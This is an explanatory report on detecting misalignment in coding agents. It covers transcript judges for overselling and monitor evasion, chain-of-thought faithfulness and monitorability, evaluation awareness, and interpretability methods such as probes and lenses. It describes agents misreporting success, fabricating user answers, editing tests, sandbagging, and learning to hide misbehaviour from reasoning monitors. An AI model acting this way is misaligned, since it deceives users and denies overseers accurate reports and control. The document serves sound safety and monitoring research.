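Transluce searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for behaviour that creates a false impression of success, which an agent that seeks acceptance would be expected to show. About 5,000 sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Its report, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, divides the behaviour into overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its work without permission.

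The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable a description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, then edited the rubric it drafted. To find overselling, the judge first collects every claim the agent made to the user about its work, then looks for evidence on each one in the tool results and written reasoning. A claim counts as overselling if the evidence contradicts it, or if the agent claimed to have checked something it hadn't. The agent is excused only if it warned the user about the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" is not enough when the agent never ran the tests.

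The judge, Claude Opus 5, also marked each case as severe or not. A case was severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or if the conduct was flagrant, such as when the agent's reasoning showed it knew its claim was false. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol argue as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. They reviewed the disagreements themselves and changed the rubrics again.

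| Sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Someone could summarise the same SWE-chat search as "a third of sessions" or "one session in fifty", depending on how severe a case must be to count. In one of the milder cases, an agent listed a menu link it had just written under "verified working", although it could not log in to see the link. In one of the severe cases, an agent used a broken tool to ask its user 16 questions. Every answer came back empty, and the agent recorded a specific decision for each question as though the user had made it.

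The delivery-charge run would be harder to judge. The agent truthfully reported that all the tests passed, so the overselling rubric might not flag the run. The monitor evasion rubric covers changing a test to make it pass, but exempts an agent that repairs a test that is wrong. To tell the difference, the judge has to know that £50 orders should qualify for free delivery. If the shop's policy isn't in the transcript, the developer has to add it to the judge's instructions.

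The search found behaviour that fits the goal of winning acceptance, but separate bad habits could also explain it. After reading the severe cases of monitor evasion, Transluce attributed many of them to overeagerness, since agents often called it "pragmatic" to skip a check. This explanation is plausible but relies on the agents' own account. Almost half of those cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit review rules to break.

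To test the goal more directly, the shop's developer could search for runs without tests in which the agent knew of a fault and wrote a report. She could then compare how often it left the fault out of the report when it expected a person to review the work and when it did not. A large difference across several kinds of work would be better evidence of a goal than any overall rate. She would still need an experiment to confirm the goal, because reviewed and unreviewed tasks may differ in other ways.

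### How often judges are wrong

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested Scout scanners on 742 agent transcripts that had not been used to develop the scanners. The scanners looked for flaws in the tests themselves, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including flaws that human reviewers would have struggled to find without help. They also missed some, and their performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the model acting as judge. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled these transcripts, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

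It is not known how quickly judges get worse as transcripts get longer. Dubois and colleagues list this as an open question and note that language models tend to miss items in the middle of a long text. They suggest splitting long transcripts into pieces, but a judge that sees one piece at a time can't detect a contradiction between the final report and a test result from hours earlier.

Using several judges reduces the effect of one judge's random mistake. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has several models rate their confidence in a finding from 1 to 10, and has reported findings that average at least 5. But Pilditch and colleagues point out that judges can agree and still be wrong, because they could all misread the rubric in the same way. Only comparison with a trusted answer, usually a human expert's, can show whether the judges are right.

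False alarms are a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs contain real deception, and a judge catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 19 deceptive runs and 499 innocent ones, so about 96 per cent of its flags will be wrong. This is why Transluce's second model was useful.

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it covers enough runs. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many transcripts a scanner must check without a detection to rule out a flaw that affects 5 per cent of them, if the scanner catches half of the cases. The chance of a detection in any one transcript is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the chance of no detection in *n* transcripts is 0.975ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at about 120 transcripts. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, the same calculation gives about 6,000. The calculation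 assumes that every case is equally easy to catch, which would be false for an agent that hides its misconduct.

### What a search misses

A rubric about edited tests will not catch an agent that sends its work to the most lenient reviewer. Developers can reduce this problem by asking broader questions, such as whether the agent did anything its user would object to. Dubois and colleagues also suggest adding an "other" category so that a judge can report cases that fit no existing category. Both methods still depend on the judge noticing that something is odd.

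Things the agent failed to do are also hard to find. Transluce decided not to measure laziness, partly because proving that an agent neglected something means checking the entire transcript. Transect, the tool that Pilditch and colleagues built on Scout, partly solves this by dividing a whole run into labelled phases on a timeline, which can make a missing phase visible. In the run that produced a research paper, the timeline showed plenty of operational work and writing but little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. An analyst would notice the gap only if they had thought to include that phase among the labels.

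Plans spread over many runs are even harder to detect, because the judge normally reads each run separately. Suppose that a week after the delivery-charge run, the agent reads its own note about the out-of-date test and deletes the test, and a month later it reports that the delivery code has no failing tests. The second run looks like reasonable cleanup, and the report in the third is true. Clustering would not help if the judge had flagged neither run.

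To find such a sequence, the developer would have to search by what the runs share. Pilditch and colleagues wrote scanners that traced which agents used the same files within a single run. The shop's developer could do the same across months of runs if her records show which run wrote each line of the memory file and which runs later loaded it. She could then give a judge the connected runs as one much longer transcript. But the judge could not tell from the sequence alone whether the agent had planned the deletion when it wrote the note or had relied on its own mistaken note.

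## Does an agent's written reasoning show why it acts?

The judges that search transcripts often rely on the agent's written reasoning. In the delivery-charge run, the agent wrote that the test and the program disagreed and that it would change the test to match the program. If that is why it made the edit, the edit was probably a mistake. But developers train models to write reasoning that leads to high scores, which doesn't necessarily teach them to report their reasons accurately.

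### Text that does some of the work

A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something. To continue a longer calculation, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input. Suppose the shop's agent has to apply three discounts to an order, each depending on the one before. It may well need to write down the subtotal after each discount, and a person who reads those subtotals sees part of the calculation. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), argues that researchers should treat a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that rely heavily on memory or planning, and less as the model's description of itself.

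Changing a 0 to 4.99 is much easier, so the model could choose the edit before it writes any reasoning, then write a sentence that makes the edit sound sensible. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which models decided on their answers before generating the reasoning. It also cites an experiment that corrupted individual reasoning steps and found that the steps stopped affecting the answer about 70 to 85 per cent of the way through.

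Davies and Bearman (2026) call this post-hoc rationalisation in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They describe two other ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words themselves don't matter. Or it may hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography.

Researchers test for each problem differently. They look for rationalisation by planting something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. To find out whether the words matter, they cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the model does worse. To detect a hidden code, they paraphrase the reasoning, which keeps its apparent meaning but destroys the code.

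### The planted-hint experiment

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons, but researchers can create a reason and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with four options, and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random. Ask the question again with a hint that points to this option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes it.
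3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. The hint presumably caused the switch.
4. Give the model's reasoning to another language model, which judges whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, divided by the number where the hint changed the answer.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. In another part of the study, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

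Both models are now old, and the 2026 figures are higher. Young's models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model had little to do with its score. The type of hint mattered much more:

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
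| A Stanford professor believes this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were most likely to disclose hints that involved breaking rules and least likely to disclose social pressure. The shop's developer suspects that her agent wants approval. If the pattern extends to agents, her agent's written reasoning will be least informative about that motive.

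Young also retested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8 per cent, up from 39 in the earlier test. But the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher scores don't show that models became three times as honest in a year. The definition alone can make a large difference. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9 per cent with a stricter judge, but 97.3 per cent when Young searched the reasoning for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge often classified their answers as reached some other way.

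Step 3 is also imperfect, because a model that is unsure of its answer might switch to the hinted option by chance. Its reasoning would then have no influence from the hint to mention. Young reduced the randomness by always taking the model's most likely next word, but asked each question only once without a hint. Any chance switches would distort the first row of the table most, since the hint in that row changed the fewest answers.

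*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly that it is too strict to call reasoning unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint, because this assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a step-by-step story. An experiment that Young cites supports the idea that omissions need not be deceptive. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones, and a model has little reason to discuss a hint that agrees with its own working.

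Still, unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely so. One common sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter.

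### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what drove the behaviour, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect misbehaviour. It can have one property without the other. Suppose the shop's agent edits tests out of habit but writes, "The test is out of date, so I will change the expected value." The reason is false, but a reader looking for edited tests would still catch the agent because it wrote that it would change the expected value. An agent that writes only "make the tests pass" may be giving its real reason, but the reader can't tell whether it will repair the program or change the test.

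METR argues on these grounds that most safety work needs the written reasoning to contain enough information to monitor the model, but doesn't need it to be completely faithful. METR's experiments suggested that the reasoning might contain enough information for this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable released model, describes a way to measure this. The model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint affected its answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Its score is the share of real cases it detects (its recall) multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. For example, a monitor that detects 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90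 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

In these tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI says the reasoning is especially valuable for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately fails a test. Such a model may act exactly like one that can't pass, so its actions alone won't show whether it failed on purpose.

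Incomplete reasoning can also add up over many runs. Suppose an agent with a misaligned goal mentions it in only 10 per cent of the runs where the goal affects what it does. If the runs are independent, the chance that it mentions the goal at least once in 50 such runs is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 per cent.

At 2 per cent, roughly the upper limit for the reward-seeking models in Anthropic's study, the chance is 64 per cent. The calculation fails if the agent consistently leaves out the same thing, as it might if training discouraged it from mentioning its goal.

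*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) is more sceptical. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treat them as a way to make models interpretable, and warns against this assumption. METR could largely agree, since it also says not to take everything in the text at face value. The paper is right that written reasoning doesn't reliably explain why a model acts, though METR is probably right that it can help detect what the model does. This difference matters when asking whether an agent has a goal, because a monitor can catch the edited test without showing the developer whether the cause was a mistake, a habit or a wish for approval.

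### How training changes the reasoning

Developers might be tempted to train away any bad intentions that monitors find in an agent's reasoning. Suppose an automated grader reads the reasoning during reinforcement learning and deducts points whenever it states a plan to edit a test. The agent can avoid the penalty either by no longer editing tests or by editing them without writing that it will, and the second option lets it keep the reward for passing the tests.

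In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that models penalised for thoughts of misbehaving in their written reasoning learned to stop writing them down but continued to misbehave. Davies and Bearman list such penalties among the main threats to monitoring. Penalising these thoughts is worse than having no penalty, because the developer can no longer find evidence of the continuing misbehaviour in the reasoning.

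The finding supports hiding the chain of thought from automated graders. The grader scores only what the agent did, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and reports to people. If the monitor finds that an agent has been editing tests, the developer can make the test files read-only or add hidden tests, which removes the reward for cheating without punishing the agent for writing about it. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning.

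Even with this practice, training a model to write innocent-sounding final replies could also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the replies.

Reasoning can also become harder to read even when nobody penalises it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and related models used words such as "marinade", "overshadow", "illusions" and "watchers" far more often than normal English does, often with several meanings (The Decoder, *AI safety tests have a new problem*). One passage, quoted in a discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, begins "But overshadow parted illusions" and goes on to say that the model needs "cunning to purposely degrade" its answers. The same discussion compares extracting a single coherent story from such text to reading tea leaves,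 even though this passage sounds like a plan to fail a test.

The Decoder also treats mismatches between reasoning and action as a sign that reasoning is becoming unreliable. In one case, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones. But the reasoning was arguably informative here, because it showed that the model had found the correct answers. The submitted answers alone would have looked like ordinary errors.

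Apollo and OpenAI also measured how often models said they might be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, reports that the rate rose from 2 per cent early in one experimental training run to 20.6 per cent later in the run. The run was part of o3's training and came before any safety training, according to an OpenAI post quoted in the comments on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. The rise therefore came from training the model to be more capable.

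More recent work has found the same effect in OLMo 3, a model whose training is public. Researchers at UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire compared two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and found that stated awareness of being evaluated roughly doubled with the extra training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) followed up by tracing stated awareness through the stages of training. According to the review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), it was negligible in pre-training, rose with fine-tuning on examples, fell when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. In Apollo's tests, Astra stated that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest.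 Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

These statements seem to affect behaviour in some models. Covert misbehaviour became more common when OpenAI and Apollo removed the statements from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes mixed results from two other studies. One found little effect in models with public weights, while in the other, stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests.

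If a model's written reasoning mentions tests more often, the model may suspect tests more often, or it may just be more inclined to write its suspicions down. A decrease would be ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and warns that such reasoning may not stay legible as training continues. Researchers have since found unstated awareness of tests in models' activations.

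### The change with GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The main cause was that Astra's reasoning was often shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty, so it left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap in monitorability narrowed as the chains got longer.

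Length didn't explain everything. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, the same failure as in the hint experiments. Yet Astra's final answers were more open about the patient's opinion than Sol's were. On coding tasks that Astra could pass only by working around the rules, it tended to describe the workaround as ordinary programming, while Sol more often called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

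Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI tested this by preventing it from writing its reasoning, including on tasks that require an immediate number, which leave no room for working elsewhere. UK AISI's results suggest that the tasks Astra can manage this way, measured by how long they would take a person, may have become about ten times longer. The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that a model has to write down its working to do a hard task. These results weaken that argument, because it applies only to tasks that are hard for that model, and fewer tasks are hard for each new generation.

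Astra also has more control over the form of its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions such as using only lowercase letters in their chain of thought. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This control grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. A model with this control won't necessarily use it to hide anything, as Davies and Bearman point out, but it would probably need it to do so. They report that Anthropic found a slight increase in control in Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for length.

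OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, however, that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Some of the drop in flags could be due to unnoticed misbehaviour, since even monitors with full access did worse on Astra. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so when it can't do a task without written reasoning, some of that reasoning should still be readable. OpenAI also concluded that the results make it more important to develop auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought alone.

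### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some models can do several steps of reasoning between one written token and the next. An ordinary model runs its layers once for each token, whereas a looped Transformer runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the result of each pass straight into the next. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, so developers have a strong commercial reason to use them.

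Press reports claim that Astra uses looping in part of its network, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues responded that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI is also "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders can't check either claim without details of the design, so Davies and Bearman want developers to share those details with qualified evaluators. Several of the critics Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

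Researchers can sometimes read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two models that reason in internal states instead of words. On logic problems, the models could almost always reach the same answers without the internal steps. Where the steps were necessary, the researchers could recover the expected reasoning in up to 65 to 93 per cent of the cases that the models got right. They also developed a method that doesn't require knowing the expected reasoning in advance, but it found a verified explanation for only a minority of incorrect answers, compared with most correct ones. This seriously limits its use for investigating misbehaviour, where the reasoning is unlikely to be what the investigator expected.

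In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a model to answer in English but write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They then gave it 50 questions that each took several steps. For example, to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California.

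Fang and Marks tried to recover the reasoning from the activations alone, without using the cipher. In the later middle layers, the activations often indicated the English word that the model was about to write in code. A second model turned these words into readable paragraphs, which matched much of the original reasoning. But Fang and Marks had made the model by lightly retraining one that already reasoned in English, so it may have kept working in English internally and encoded the words only at the end. They caution that a code that developed during reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English so neatly.

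## How can an agent's internal states be put into words?

When an agent's written reasoning is missing or misleading, its activations may still show what it was computing, but they are hard to read. In a model of the size used earlier to work out storage costs, a single layer produces 8,192 unlabelled numbers for each token. Researchers can turn these numbers into words in several ways, with results ranging from a yes or no about one concept to a paragraph of English. Longer outputs give an investigator more ideas but also contain more claims that can be wrong. All of these methods need white-box access, so in the delivery-charge example the company that trained the model, not the shop, would have to use them.

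### Probes

A probe takes the activations at one point and tests for one concept that a researcher has chosen. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and reports the concept if the total is above a threshold *c*:

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d > *c*

Here *h*₁ to *h*_d are the activations and *w*₁ to *w*_d are the weights, which the researcher works out from labelled examples. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the simplest approach with an imaginary model that has three neurons. The researcher collects activations from many contexts that involve the concept and averages them. It often helps to subtract the average from contexts without the concept, so that whatever the two sets share cancels out. Suppose a researcher wants to detect an agent gaming a test:

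| | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when agents game a test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average when agents repair the program | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weights (the difference) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With these weights, the average gaming example scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the average repair scores 0.22, so a threshold halfway between them is 0.48. If the shop's agent has activations of (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) just before its edit, the score is 0.48 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.60, which is above the threshold, so the probe flags the edit. This calculation takes very little compute compared with running the model, so a developer can apply a probe to every token an agent reads or writes.

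Probes typically err by detecting something that accompanied the concept in the training examples, rather than the concept itself. If most of the gaming examples involved impossible tasks, the probe may be detecting impossible tasks. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on situations unlike those it learned from. The LessWrong post *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* did this with agents instructed to collude with one another. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Earlier probes for deception, in a model with 70 billion weights, had reached 0.96 to 0.999. The collusion probe, in a model with 8 billion, reached only about 0.60 to 0.66, and about 0.55 to 0.60 on scenarios left out of its training. Even a perfect score would have been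 ambiguous, because a probe that detected the instruction to collude would do just as well as one that detected the intention.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it while the agent is working. That would be very useful to a developer, but a probe alone can't show that a model "knows" it is reward hacking, as the title claims. As with other concept detectors, a rule against shortcuts might also trigger the signal. The probe might well respond the same way to an agent that edits tests out of habit and one that wants approval.

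### When most flags are wrong

Like the judges that search transcripts, an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 94 per cent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7 per cent of good ones, and 1 session in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 sessions, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good:

Bad sessions flagged: 0.94 × 100 = 94

Good sessions flagged: 0.087 × 99,900 ≈ 8,691

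Share of flags that are correct: 94 ÷ (94 + 8,691) ≈ 1.1 per cent

For half of its flags to be correct, the probe would have to wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of good sessions, roughly a ninetieth of the present rate. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would miss more bad sessions.

The flags are still useful as a first filter. Of the 91,215 sessions the probe doesn't flag, only 6 are bad, so a developer can concentrate on the other 9 per cent. Suppose a language model then reads the flagged transcripts, confirms 95 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the good ones. It would pass on about 89 bad sessions and 174 good ones, so about a third of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two stages make unrelated errors. If both mistake legitimate security testing for an attack, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms.

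According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI monitors its models in stages, using activation probes to look for suspicious patterns, reviewer models to examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can read the full transcript before the system alerts a person.

The same probe is much more useful where misbehaviour is common, as reward hacking can be during training. If 1 in 10 sessions involved misbehaviour, about 55 per cent of the probe's flags would be correct.

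### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher has to choose a probe's concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from the activations without labels. It represents each activation as a combination of a few of these features.

The usual reason for needing a dictionary is that single neurons don't seem to match single concepts. In the Astral Codex Ten guide's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With such combinations, a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but a researcher who looks only at neuron 1 can't tell "cat" from "chair".

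The autoencoder has two steps. An encoder turns the activation *h* into feature strengths *f*, most of which are zero, and a decoder uses those strengths to build a copy *ĥ* of the activation:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d*f* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise a loss, which in the standard version is

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*_m).

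The first term is the sum of the squared errors in the copy. The second is a penalty for using features, and *λ* sets its size.

Suppose the dictionary contains cat = (1, 1, 0), chair = (1, 0, 1) and bread = (0, 1, 1), and *λ* is 0.1. The activation (1.2, 0.9, 0.3) equals 0.9 cat plus 0.3 chair. Using both features gives no error, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.12. Leaving out chair lowers the penalty by 0.03 but adds an error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which raises the loss to 0.27, so the autoencoder does better using both.

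If the chair's strength is only 0.03, however, reporting it adds a penalty of 0.003 and leaving it out adds an error of just 0.0018, so training favours leaving it out. A faint trace of a goal could disappear from the list for the same reason, even if the goal strongly affected what the agent did next.

The output is a list of numbered features and their strengths. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. This step causes many of the errors. The Astral Codex Ten guide describes a feature that researchers labelled "God" but that could also activate on vaguely awe-inspiring text or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also got different dictionaries of features from the same model. On practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods.

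Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a set of features can also have unpredictable gaps. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data may have no feature, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

Researchers can partly check a feature's label by strengthening or weakening the feature and watching how the model's behavior changes. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes an early chat interface for doing this. If strengthening a feature labeled "failing test" makes an agent talk about failing tests, that suggests the feature both carries information about failing tests and affects what the agent does.

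Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has recently challenged the usual reason for needing a dictionary. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main job. If he is right, researchers could read many neurons directly and avoid the errors that a second network introduces. *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter post that reviews the claim and the reactions to it, calls the work solid but overstated in some ways, and cautions that the 90 per cent isn't comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent.

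### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A language model already contains a way of turning activations into words. After the last layer, it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, *W*_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it uses these scores to choose the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer *ℓ*, as if the model had to stop there and answer:

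logit lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*h*_ℓ))

The function "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words. Fang and Marks used this method to recover the English words behind reasoning written in ROT-13.

The logit lens assumes that a pattern of numbers means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This is roughly true of late layers, but in early layers the method often produces nonsense. A variant called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. The correction tends to give the final answer at earlier layers, so it can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see.

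Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate the correction from cause and effect instead. They work out how a tiny change to each number in a middle layer would change each number in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects what an activation generally makes the model likely to say, and not what it did in one context:

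*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Jacobian lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ*h*_ℓ))

The output is again a ranked list of words, but it can include words the model is not about to write. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it gave the rest of "crookedly".

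The words on the list also affect what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model named rugby.

Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens can describe the *J-space*. It consists of every activation that can be built by adding a small number of the lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. To test what it does, the researchers split a concept's activation pattern into the parts inside and outside the J-space and repeated the exchange with each. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern, but exchanging it put the new concept among the model's five most likely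 answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

When the J-space was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The researchers compare this to the global workspace theory of the human mind, in which a small amount of information is available for speech and deliberate thought while most processing happens without it. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the result doesn't settle whether it does.

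The comparison suggests that the lens is more likely to show a plan that needs several steps of reasoning than a habit. In one example, the lens showed Sonnet 4.5 noticing a bug in some code. If "bug" appeared while the shop's agent was reading the delivery program, that would be evidence against the edit being an honest mistake. But the list wouldn't show whether the agent thought the bug was in the program or the test.

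The lens can also list a word for the wrong reason. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, the lens listed it less often than when they told models to focus on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the model was asked for the part of speech. A tendency could likewise affect an agent's actions without any word for it appearing. The basic lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, so "free delivery threshold" would appear in pieces or not at all. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

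### Activation oracles

An investigator who has only a list of words must guess how they fit together. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, can reply in sentences. The investigator inserts one or more activations where the oracle would normally receive the numbers for a word, then adds a question, such as "What is the assistant trying to do?"

The oracle has to learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes three sources for the standard training:

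- **Conversations with a known instruction.** If the researchers know that an instruction made a model talk about quantum mechanics, they can take activations from the conversation and write questions about the model's behaviour with correct answers.
- **Yes-or-no tasks.** The oracle decides whether a given description fits the text that produced the activations.
- **Missing text.** The oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations in a web page, which requires no labels.

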